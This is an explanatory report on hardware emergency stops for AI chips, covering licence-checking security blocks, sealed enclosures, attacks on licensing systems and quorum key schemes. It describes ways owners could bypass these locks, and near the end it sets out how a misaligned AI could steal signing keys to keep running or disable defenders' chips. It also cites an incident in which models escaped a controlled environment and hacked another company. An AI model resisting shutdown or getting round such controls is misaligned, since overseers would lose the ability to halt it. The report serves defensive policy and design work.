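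When the power comes on, a block's usage allowance is zero and it does not perform its normal function. It generates a random 128-bit nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the owner, who forwards them to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for each nonce, and the controller delivers the licences to the blocks. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into its circuitry. A valid licence raises the block's allowance by a set amount. The allowance then falls by one with every operation, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

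The controller and the owner don't have to be trustworthy, because a forged licence fails the signature check and an old one doesn't match the current nonce. The block also holds no secret for an attacker to extract. The owner can't replace the built-in public key, but the authority can't either, even if someone steals the matching private key.

The nonces come from a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth with tiny, unpredictable variations in timing. One published design needs only 70 transistors. Under Petrie's assumptions, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would use about 3.65 trillion licences over five years. (The paper gives 36 trillion, apparently by mistake.) The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^26.

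The operation a block controls can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Other blocks might do additions. Blocks in busy parts of the chip would use up their allowances first, so the chip might produce wrong results before it stopped altogether. Operators would need a warning in time to save their work, but the paper does not provide for one.

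### What thousands of blocks would cost

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cited a compact version with about 9,000 logic gates, the small circuits that combine individual bits. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounded up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

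This figure excludes the circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip, and Petrie warned that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout. Blocks could also fail in the locked position. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 1 per cent of chips would have at least one failed block. Petrie expected chipmakers to manage this risk with the methods they already use for other components.

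More blocks also require more signatures. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the authority would sign 2 billion licences a day. With 10,000 blocks each, it would sign 20 billion a day, or about 230,000 a second.

Every renewal also sends data out of the building. A thousand nonces come to 16 kilobytes per chip, and Petrie acknowledged that operators of disconnected data centres might fear leaks. Their concern would be reasonable, since encrypted data looks like random numbers.

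### What an attacker would have to do

Petrie aimed to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary he considers is a secret, non-state project with expert engineers and $1 billion, or $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. A more ambitious version of the design would have to withstand a government that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a government might have helped make the chips, or might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

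The 10,000-chip threshold suits large training runs. An attacker who wanted to keep a finished model running might need only a hundred chips and could then spend $10 million on each. The paper does not claim to protect against such an attacker.

One physical attack is to change a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, which can cut and add material. Petrie argued that the common gallium-based tools are too coarse for the most advanced chips, and that an attacker would need thousands of precise edits per chip. He also proposed placing the security transistors right beside the ones they control, so that an imprecise edit would break the chip. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that ion beams and the electron microscopes used to study chips are getting cheaper, which may make the attack more practical over time.

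Voltage glitching becomes harder because the attacker has to fool thousands of separate circuit blocks, which could make their checks at random times. However, a block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance while the power is on, so the attacker wouldn't have to fool them all at once and could keep trying the rest. Petrie also suggested detectors that would reset a block's allowance when they sensed a glitch, which would help to prevent this.

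An attacker might also avoid the blocks by writing software that uses only circuits no block controls. Petrie proposed auditing the layout to make sure that every route through the chip passes several blocks. In his introduction he says an attacker would have to defeat every block, but later he says a majority. The difference matters because chipmakers already sell processors with defective sections switched off, so a chip can often work without part of its circuitry. Blocks on routes that the whole chip shares would be harder to do without than blocks inside one of many identical calculating units.

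### Mixing different kinds of block

Thousands of identical blocks could all have the same flaw. If someone found a way to forge signatures, for example, every block would accept the forgeries. Petrie therefore sketched three alternatives that a chipmaker could build alongside the main design.

One design forms each nonce by combining the block's identity number with a count of the licences it has used, so no nonce repeats. This avoids the need for random numbers, whose quality is hard to verify. Like the firmware design, it records each licence by altering a one-time fuse. But writing to the fuses takes a high voltage from outside the block. If an attacker cut off that supply, the count might stop rising, and the block might then accept an old licence again.

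Another alternative avoids public-key cryptography, since a future quantum computer might be able to work out the private key. Instead, the block and the authority share a secret 256-bit key. An attacker could extract this key from the chip, so each block would need a different key to ensure that an extracted one unlocks only that block.

The last design uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. A nonce specifies 50 positions in the list, and the licence is the bits at those positions. An owner who recorded every licence would gradually learn the list, but would know at most half of it after about 100 licences, which Petrie thought enough for five years of monthly renewals. A typical nonce would then include 25 unknown bits, and trying all 2^25 combinations at one a second would take about a year.

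That estimate is too generous if the owner can request new nonces. About one nonce in 84,000 would require ten unknown bits or fewer. An owner making one request a second would get such a nonce in about a day on average, and could answer it in at most 1,024 guesses. The block would have to limit both guesses and nonce requests.

None of the alternatives is clearly better than the main design, but they have different weaknesses. If a chip combines several designs and each controls something essential, an attacker who defeats one still can't use the chip. However, this means more designs to test, and any of them might lock out a legitimate owner by mistake.

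### A guarded processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would concentrate the protection in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" could inspect data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world, and block uses that broke agreed rules. Its design would be open source, so that rival governments could check it for backdoors.

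The proposal covers much more than emergencies. For example, the guarantee processor could certify how much computing went into a model without revealing the model. It could also act as an emergency stop if its rules required a current licence for all use, which Petrie and colleagues described as effectively a remote off-switch.

Changing the rules during a crisis would be much slower. In one example, the processor blocks the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. An unwilling owner could delay a new rule until that deadline, so an emergency stop would still need short licences.

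They also suggested that a chip whose licence had expired could still allow a few uses, such as work on small clusters or running models that authorities had approved as safe. This would spare harmless users, but it could also leave a dangerous model running. They acknowledged that irrevocable approval is risky because people may not discover a model's dangers until long after its release.

David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, wanted the device to enforce its rules by itself, without reporting anything to an authority, but he and his co-authors concluded that early versions probably couldn't. A chip can't observe malicious intent, and many safety properties don't yet have definitions precise enough for it to test. An emergency stop requires less of the device, because people decide when to halt and the processor only has to check a licence.

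Ansari considered FlexHEG easier to harden than Petrie's design because it has one boundary to defend, but noted that its guarantee processor is again a single point of failure. Petrie's blocks are redundant but lie exposed across the chip. Ansari also pointed out that nobody had published how much performance a chip loses when all its data passes through a second processor. The two designs could be combined, and Petrie listed enclosures among the defences for his blocks.

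### Keeping the owner out

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-respondent one acts when it detects a breach, for example by erasing keys. Ansari argued that tamper evidence is the right standard for verifying treaties, because the fear of discovery deters cheating. In an emergency, however, an owner might defy the authority openly, and evidence found at the next inspection would come too late, so an emergency stop needs a tamper-respondent enclosure that disables the chip before the owner can bypass the lock.

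Enclosures of this kind already protect devices that handle cryptographic keys. *Technical Options* lists four products, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them when the report came out in 2025, though someone had broken an older IBM device. According to the report, it was uncertain whether the newer ones could withstand an attack by a government.

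An AI chip is harder to enclose than a smart card or other low-power device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* explains that much of the research on tamper protection concerns those devices, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts. The enclosure has to release the resulting heat without giving an attacker access to the chip. It also has to detect intrusion when the power is off, which might require a battery inside.

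An alternative is to derive a key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so that breaking the wall destroys the key. The chip would need that key to decrypt something essential, such as its firmware. *Technical Options* identifies two weaknesses. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless other sensors are monitoring for tampering. And an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy of the firmware might be able to use it on every chip.

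Suggested responses to a breach of the enclosure range from deleting the chip's startup key to igniting a thin layer of reactive particles that burns out the circuits. Destroying the chip makes false alarms expensive. A data centre with 25,000 enclosures would have about five false alarms a week if each enclosure gave one in a hundred years. Technicians also could not open an enclosure to repair a faulty chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. An attacker who took over the licensing system could then stop the chips but not destroy them.

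*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a sealed, tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and run the model. The device is meant to prevent theft, but the work on enclosures could also help in building an emergency stop.

### How far the work has got

Petrie's security blocks are only a proposal. He published no chip layout, simulation or test results, and left open who should authorise their use. FlexHEG is slightly further along. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a proof of concept made from ordinary components for under $5,000 a unit, though the device was not meant to meet all the security requirements. A later prototype uses detailed power measurements to monitor what a chip is doing. Neither is evidence that an enclosure could keep out a determined owner.

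*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, rates designs that require major changes to AI chips as less promising than ones that owners can add to existing hardware. It suggests that the extra cost might be a small percentage of the price because the chips are already so expensive, but gives no estimate. Petrie was one of its ten authors, so it isn't wholly independent of the proposals it reviews.

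*Technical Options* estimates that chipmakers would take one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, it would end between late 2030 and late 2034. The older chips would still work after that, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects them to run for years with limited or no guarantees.

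Buyers would have to ask for the new features early. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against the most capable attackers, advises them to specify security features while the chipmaker is still designing the chip. *Technical Options* suggests replacing the network controller, which links an accelerator to the others in a data centre, with a version that also acts as the guarantee processor. This could avoid some of the delay of designing a new chip, and other manufacturers might be able to make the part. However, an owner could separate it from the chip more easily than a built-in lock.

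The most detailed follow-up from 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, examines what the chip does once a stop order arrives. It tested ways of slowing a simulated Nvidia A100 by restricting its on-chip memory. Cutting one kind of memory to an eighth of its normal capacity slowed the processing of a user's prompt by up to 80 per cent but barely affected the generation of the answer. Delaying access to the same memory mainly slowed the generation instead, so designers would need both controls to slow the whole job. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second at 1.4 GHz. These results assume that attackers cannot alter the chip's circuits, and security blocks and sealed enclosures have yet to be shown to prevent that.

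## Protecting the off-switch from attackers

Security blocks and sealed enclosures protect against owners who want to run chips without permission. Other attackers might want to stop chips that their owners are entitled to run. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie aims to prevent both kinds of attack and to keep anyone from using the blocks to leak data or tamper with a chip's calculations.

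Under a dead-man's switch, an attacker who wants to keep chips running needs a different attack from one who wants to stop them. Someone who steals the authority's private key can sign licences that keep chips running, but can't use the key to stop any, because the chips have no off command. To stop chips, an attacker has to prevent licences from arriving or from working. The main security objection to remote disablement is that attackers could stop chips. Any feature that can disable a chip adds to its attack surface, the set of places where an attacker could get in or do damage. Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

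### Attacks that let forbidden chips run

A stolen private key would defeat the lock on every chip that trusts the matching public key. The authority might not find out for some time, because forged licences would not appear in its records. The best clue might be that some chips had stopped requesting licences, but chips that were switched off or scrapped would also stop.

Recovery from the theft of a private key would depend on where the matching public key is stored. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the manufacturer could issue new firmware with a different public key, but an owner using the stolen key would refuse to install it. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuitry, so the stolen key would unlock the affected chips for as long as they work.

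Petrie's main defences are requiring several parties to approve each use of the key and keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing it. An intruder who took over the computer connected to the module might still be able to request signatures. In the firmware design, where licences carry only serial numbers, the intruder could obtain years of licences in a few hours. In the 2025 design, each licence must match a nonce that the chip has just generated, so the intruder could sign only for nonces awaiting a licence at the time.

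Opponents of kill switches often cite the Clipper chip, which also failed because users could escape control. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and data while still letting the government listen. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that each encrypted message began with a data field containing an encrypted copy of the message's key. The government could decrypt this copy using key parts held by two agencies. A receiving chip decrypted the message only if the field passed a check.

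Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the check relied on a value only 16 bits long. That allows about 65,000 possibilities, few enough to try them all, so a user could get the chip to accept a false field that was useless to the government. The user then had strong encryption and no wiretap. (Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, which rules out a search of this kind.)

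The flaw Blaze reported in Clipper did not let strangers listen to anyone's calls. CyberScoop's 2026 opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* claims that it let unauthorised parties exploit the government's backdoor, and Nvidia wrote that flaws in Clipper could let malicious parties tamper with the software. Neither description fits Blaze's account. Clipper's critics did ask how the government would secure its database of keys, which is closer to today's objection, but Blaze reported no theft from it. Only AT&T released a full product based on Clipper, so the case also provides little evidence about attacks on a widely used system.

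The US standards agency, NIST (1994), replied to Blaze that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. That answer was reasonable for users who did not try to evade the wiretap, but it would be inadequate for an emergency stop, which has to work even when owners are trying to evade the stop.

More recent research undermined remote attestation, the signed reports that a licensing authority would use to check which firmware a chip runs. In work disclosed in 2025 and described in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel server processors use to sign such reports. The processors' security status was fully up to date. With the keys, the researchers could sign false reports. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their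 own, which passed Nvidia's check even though their work ran without any of the protection the check was supposed to confirm.

This was possible because a remote party verifies such a system using two reports, one from the main processor and one from the GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). If the main processor's report is unreliable, the GPU's report may come from a GPU in another machine. Chuang and colleagues did not report extracting a GPU's own key, so an authority with a record of every GPU's public key could still tell which chip had signed a report. The attack would do more harm if the authority relied on the main processor to state which GPUs a server contained or whether they had used up their licences.

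The attack requires physical access to the machine, which Intel (2025) treats as out of scope. AMD, whose processors were also affected, took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fix. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that this kind of hardware is supposed to withstand physical access. Whether or not the exclusion is reasonable for cloud customers, a licence check must withstand physical attacks, because the owner it restrains has the machine.

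Better hardware may take years, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic. Some users now accept reports only from processors known to be in secure buildings, but an authority facing a defiant owner can't assume that the building is secure. Some of these attacks also don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted a secret that attestation relies on from an older generation of AMD server processors.

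### Stopping chips by cutting off their licences

A dead-man's switch stops a chip whenever licences fail to arrive, so an attacker can shut the chip down by cutting its connection, without needing a key or forging anything. Designers can't remove this weakness without making the switch easy to evade, because if the chip kept running after losing contact, its owner could simply unplug the cable.

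An attack on the central licensing service could eventually stop every chip that depends on it, while an attack on one site's connection would stop only that site. Neither would take effect immediately if the chips held spare licences. With daily licences and three spares, for example, no chip would stop for three days, and the defenders would know about the attack from the first missed renewal.

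If operators had to carry nonces and licences on storage devices, as Petrie suggested for outages, the amount of data would be manageable. A site with 25,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each would produce 400 megabytes of nonces, which fits on a memory stick, and the returned signatures would take up a few times as much. The authority would need staff and equipment ready to do this for many sites at once, and each round trip would have to finish before the licences expired. The larger drawback is that the reserve delays a deliberate halt.

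A power cut would wipe out the reserve in the 2025 design, because a restarted chip needs new licences. An attacker who interrupted both the electricity and the licensing service could stop a site immediately, and it would stay down until licences were available again. Backup power would therefore be part of the defence.

The closest precedent for a mass shutdown is the attack on Viasat, a US satellite internet company, on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder entered the trusted network used to manage home modems in Europe and sent them legitimate management commands. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory. Large numbers of modems left the network within about 45 minutes.

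The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, according to *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, The Record's report on a later talk by Viasat's head of information security and an NSA official. It also caused 5,800 wind turbines in Germany to malfunction. Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

The modems were not physically damaged, and a factory reset could restore them. But replacing a modem was often the quickest repair, so Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to distributors by the end of March. Thousands of the old modems never worked again, according to The Record. While Viasat tried to restore service, the attackers flooded its systems with requests so that modems could not reconnect. A licensing authority should expect similar interference, and a reserve long enough for an ordinary fault may be too short for an attack.

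Viasat's modems stopped because they executed commands, so the episode is most relevant to a chip with an off command. Attackers who could only block licences would have to keep blocking them until the reserve ran out. Viasat reported that its network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days. A one-week reserve would probably have covered that period, but a one-day reserve might not have. The comparison is approximate because repairing a network is a different job from replacing customers' modems.

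### Destroying the keys

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, chips would keep running until their allowances ended, as they would if the connection were cut. Repairing the servers would not restart them, because nobody could sign new licences. Chips of the 2025 design would never work again, but the manufacturer could rescue chips of the firmware design by issuing firmware with a new public key.

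Petrie proposes storing encrypted backups of the key in several distant places and strictly controlling who can enter them. Each extra backup makes the key harder to destroy but gives a thief another copy to look for. Encryption helps, though someone then has to protect the keys that unlock the backups. If a fire or software error destroyed the main copy, staff would have to recover a backup before the chips' reserve ran out, so the authority would need to rehearse the recovery.

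Petrie's design also allows more than one built-in public key. A chipmaker could include a spare and keep its private key offline in a vault, unused in normal operation. If the main key were lost, the chipmaker could switch to the spare. The spare private key would be just as valuable to a thief, but an intruder who broke into the daily signing system would not find it there.

### Flaws and sabotage inside the chip

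A flaw in the security blocks could stop chips even while the licensing service was working. It might stop only a few chips, or every chip of one model at once if the flaw depended on something they shared, such as a counter reaching its limit. No reserve would help, because the blocks would be ignoring valid licences or losing the allowance they had. The manufacturer could fix a firmware flaw with an update, but not a flaw in the circuits of chips it had already sold.

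Ordinary component testing is designed mainly to find accidental faults, but an attacker would search for the rare conditions that testers had missed. Some of the defences could also be misused. If a detector clears a block's allowance when it senses interference, an intruder or a faulty power supply could stop a lawful owner's chip by setting it off.

Combining several designs of block, as Petrie suggested, makes it harder for an attacker to unlock a chip but easier to stop one. Suppose a chip has all four of his designs and needs every one of them to work, and that each design has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that lets an attacker fool it and a separate 1 per cent chance of a flaw that lets an attacker freeze it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that an attacker can fool all four designs and unlock the chip is one in 100 million. But freezing any one design stops the chip, and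 the chance that this is possible is nearly 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a chip with a single design. Designers would have to test each design for both kinds of flaw before adding it.

Someone involved in designing or manufacturing a chip could also alter it to bypass the blocks or misuse them. The saboteur could choose when the altered chips stopped, and the owners would have no warning. Petrie proposed auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to look for changes.

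The number of chips inspectors must sample and destroy depends on how many the saboteur has altered. Destroying 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of catching an alteration present in 1 per cent of all chips. If only 100 chips in a million are altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 30,000 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a mass shutdown, which requires changes to many chips, than at finding a small number that someone has secretly unlocked. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every alteration they see, which is optimistic for a chip with 80 billion transistors.

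### Who might attack

A hostile state might want to stop its rival's chips at the start of a war. US and European officials believe Russia attacked Viasat for a similar reason, to disrupt Ukrainian communications. The attacker would lose little if its own chips did not depend on the same licences. Sabotaging the chips during manufacture would suit a surprise attack better than cutting off the licensing service, because chips with several days of licences in reserve would keep running after the cutoff.

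An insider at the licensing authority could leak keys, destroy them or hold up renewals. Requiring several people to approve each signature protects against a leak, but it can let a smaller group block licences by refusing to take part. An insider at a data centre is a lesser concern, since anyone who can reach the machines can already turn them off. Viasat's experience suggests that an authority might not know whether an insider had helped the attackers. Viasat blamed a wrongly configured remote-access system in its 2022 report, but its head of information security later said the company still did not know how the attackers had first entered that system, and had considered whether an insider was involved.

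A misaligned AI could have reasons for both kinds of attack. Stolen keys would let it keep its own chips running after the authority tried to halt them. Disabling other chips could stop the systems that defenders use to find it, including AI models running on licensed hardware. Blocking all licences would also stop the AI's own chips unless they had unusually large licence reserves or no licence check. A large stock of chips without the check would therefore make this attack more attractive.

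In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. DW identified the target as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and reported that its co-founder Thomas Wolf called the incident "very different" from ordinary cyberattacks. The incident shows that an AI can break into a company's systems by itself, though not that one could extract keys from a hardware security module. But a licensing service can't keep its main keys entirely offline, because it may have to sign tens of thousands of licences a second. Each licensed data centre would also regularly exchange data with the service, so the authority's computers would have to treat every request from a chip as potentially hostile.

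### How much risk a licence check adds

Supporters of licensing reply that an open, audited check is not a secret backdoor. Openness matters for security as well as for consent. The NSA kept Clipper's encryption method and much of its design secret, so Blaze had to experiment on a sample device from the agency to learn how the safeguards behaved. If the agency had published the design in 1993, outside researchers might have found the short check value before anyone made the chips. Early review is especially valuable for a licence check built into circuits, because nobody can repair the chips afterwards.

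Publishing the design does not protect the servers that issue licences, though, and an attacker who wants to cut them off has little or no use for a secret flaw. Openness therefore addresses the fear of hidden access better than the fear of a mass shutdown. Public debate often confuses the two. CyberScoop's article calls a shutdown order for AI models a backdoor, although it concedes that Clipper endangered the confidentiality of messages, while the proposed law would endanger the availability of AI systems. It also describes another bill, the Chip Security Act, as a mandate for kill switches in chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids them.

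Another reply is that owners already trust whoever signs their chips' firmware. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could sign firmware that disabled a chip, whether or not the chip had a licence check. Thieves have already taken signing credentials from Nvidia. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and threatened to publish what it had taken unless Nvidia removed the mining limit from its RTX 30 series graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. This demand suggests that a licence check, which restricts chips far more, would also give people a reason to attack the company that maintains it.

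The leaked material included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other programs. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2022) confirmed that they had expired in 2014 and 2018. Criminals still used them to sign malicious software, and a security consultant told ITPro in *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) that Windows would install a driver signed with them despite their expiry. Microsoft could block the certificates by adding them to a revocation list. A security block with a single built-in public key would have no expiry date or revocation list to check.

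The theft shows that a leading chipmaker can lose signing credentials to fairly ordinary criminals, though these certificates were for Windows software, so it is not evidence that anyone could have signed GPU firmware. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government review, described Lapsus$ as a loosely organised group that included juveniles. The group got into well-defended organisations without the previously unknown software flaws that the most advanced attackers use. Organisations with several layers of defence and stronger login methods than text-message codes resisted such groups best, and a licensing authority could adopt both protections.

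Chip owners still risk less by trusting a firmware signer than by depending on a licence. Someone who steals a firmware key has to get the bad firmware onto each machine, and owners can delay an update or test it on a few chips first. If the manufacturer's servers fail, chips that are already working continue to work. Under licensing, chips stop if they go too long without a renewal from the authority. The licence check therefore adds little to the risk of forged approvals but creates a new risk of mass shutdown. The size of that risk depends on how long the chips can run without contact.

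Petrie also recommended separate signing keys for separate batches of chips. If a million chips are divided into 100 batches, a stolen key unlocks 10,000 chips and a destroyed key disables 10,000. This is far less damage than if all the chips shared one key, but 10,000 is also the number of chips whose unauthorised use Petrie's design is meant to prevent. With 1,000 batches, a thief would need ten keys to unlock that many.

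Giving each batch its own key limits the damage from an attack only if the keys are stored apart. If one signing centre held all 100 keys, an intruder could steal or destroy them together, and cutting off the centre would stop every batch even if the keys were intact. Separate centres would cost more to staff and defend. In the 2025 design, the templates used to make the chip fix the public key in its circuits, so each batch would need at least one different template, which adds a manufacturing cost. The key is easier to vary in the firmware design, but each chip would have to reject firmware intended for another batch. Otherwise, an owner could install the version that trusts a stolen key.

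## Deciding who can order a halt and who holds the keys

The licensing authority halts chips by stopping signing licenses, so choosing the authority also means choosing who can order a halt. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats that choice as out of scope, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities. The other obvious candidates are the chipmaker and a standing international body.

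### The candidates

The chipmaker could start soonest because it already signs the firmware, keeps a record of each chip's public key and runs servers that customers rely on. But Petrie thought chipmakers' conflict of interest meant they should probably not make licence decisions. His example was the bad publicity a company would get for denying a licence. The conflict would be worst in an emergency, when the company would have to stop its largest customers' machines on evidence that might turn out to be wrong.

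He suggested that the chipmaker could distribute licences instead. The regulator would sign them, and the chipmaker would pass them on through its existing servers. That way the chipmaker couldn't approve a licence by accident, and the regulator would have little infrastructure to maintain. But the chipmaker could still stop chips by failing to deliver licences, so the regulator would need another way to get them to owners.

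A chipmaker may not be independent of its government either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's board said it did not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, but did so within a week, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. A government with that much influence over a company could probably influence its licence decisions too.

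Unlike a company, a single government can compel owners to cooperate, send inspectors and draw on intelligence agencies, and its courts can review what it does. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives states this role and has chips periodically confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them. The main objection is that the government could use the same power in a trade dispute or against a company it disliked. Foreign buyers would have no say, and China already distrusts US control over the chips it imports.

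In June 2026 the US government got a model withdrawn quickly, but for more users than its restrictions covered. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

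Governments can also have conflicts of interest. Lau and colleagues reported that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions.

Several governments could share the authority, each holding a key. No single government could then keep its own chips licensed through a crisis that the others wanted to end. However, if the holders can tell whose chips they are licensing, a group of them could approve its own chips and refuse to license a rival's. Designers could prevent this by requiring holders to sign either all of a day's requests or none, but then the authority could not halt one dangerous site without halting every other.

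An international body might be more acceptable to countries that would never accept a licence issued by the US government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the 2025 proposal for a "pause button", describes how one might work. Its eight authors are mostly independent researchers, with one from the campaign group PauseAI. They want to prevent training runs above a set amount of computing, and mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial limit. Experts would regularly revise the limit as algorithms improved.

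Under the proposal, a national regulator or treaty body would set each operator's quota and issue licences. Renewals could be automatic in normal times. The authority would refuse them if, for example, someone moved a chip to a prohibited country, and it could refuse all renewals to bring about a pause. A separate oversight body would track chipmaking equipment and components so that nobody could build a secret supply of chips. The suggested models for this body are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

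Those precedents are a better argument for inspection than for a shared off-switch. IAEA inspectors check what states declare and report violations, but the agency can't turn off a member's reactor. The proposed trigger, a limit on computing, is also a poor fit for an emergency. Officials can agree on the limit in advance, but they can't use it to detect that a finished model has begun to behave dangerously. The authors acknowledged that the political will and institutions their plan needs may not yet exist.

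### How quorum signing divides the power

Under quorum signing, a licence is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders have signed it. The chip could check *k* separate signatures, but it would have to store every holder's public key. The holders could instead use a threshold signature, where each has one share of a single private key. Any *k* of them can together produce an ordinary signature without assembling the key in one place, and the chip needs only one public key.

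Petrie recommended quorums as a defence against key theft, and gave two-thirds of approved regulators as an example. With nine regulators, that would require six signatures, so a thief would have to steal six keys.

The same rule makes a halt easier. If *k* of *n* holders must sign a licence, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can halt every chip by refusing, because too few are left to approve one. In a 6-of-9 scheme, four refusals are enough. Losing four keys has the same effect, even if nobody wants a halt. For a given number of holders, raising *k* therefore makes it harder to issue licences with stolen keys but easier for a small group to halt the chips.

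The table shows this trade-off for nine holders, assuming that each is independently unavailable 5 per cent of the time.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals that halt every chip | Chance that too few holders are available | Equivalent time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.003% | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 4 | 0.06% | 5.6 hours |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8% | 3 days |
| 8 | 2 | 7% | 26 days |
| 9 | 1 | 37% | 135 days |

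On these figures, a 6-of-9 scheme looks reliable if the holders fail independently, and chips with spare licences would keep running through a short gap. But four of the holders might share a power grid, a supplier or a government. If a common cause made those four unavailable 1 per cent of the time, the risk would be about 16 times the figure in the table.

If six of nine key holders must sign an off command, any four can prevent a halt by refusing. If four keys are lost, no one can issue the command and the chips keep running. But if the chips also need licences signed by six of the nine, any four holders could still halt them by letting the licences lapse. Requiring six signatures for the off command would then not protect owners from a halt by a smaller group.

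Designers who want to require at least six holders to grant licences and at least six to halt chips would need eleven holders. They could also distribute the keys to suit a political bargain. Suppose the United States and China each held four of nine keys and a neutral state held one. If licences required six signatures, neither country could license any chips without the other, and either could stop them all. That might reassure two governments that each feared the other would press ahead, but it would also let each shut down the other's industry in an unrelated quarrel, if it was willing to shut down its own as well.

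Machines would do the signing, so each key holder would take part in a halt by switching off its own machine. The written rules about who may touch that machine would therefore matter as much as the number of keys.

### Nuclear locks and internet key ceremonies

The best-known lock of this kind on a dangerous machine is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for US nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. The troops guarding a weapon do not hold its code, so a rogue officer, an ally or a thief who takes the weapon can't use it. Later versions disable themselves after a few wrong attempts.

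Like the lock on a nuclear weapon, an emergency stop could limit wrong attempts and separate having the machine from having permission to use it. The comparison is otherwise weak. Soldiers of the state that controls the code usually guard the weapon, whereas a chip may sit for years in the building of someone who wants to break its lock. A nuclear weapon also spends nearly all its life unused, so a missing code has no effect on an ordinary day. Chips work continuously, so a lapse in permission would interrupt their work at once or as soon as the reserve ran out.

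The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, has a closer parallel. The list at the top of the system, called the root zone, has digital signatures that let computers check that nobody has altered it. These signatures expire, and if they weren't replaced, computers that check them would reject the root zone's records and many people would be unable to reach websites.

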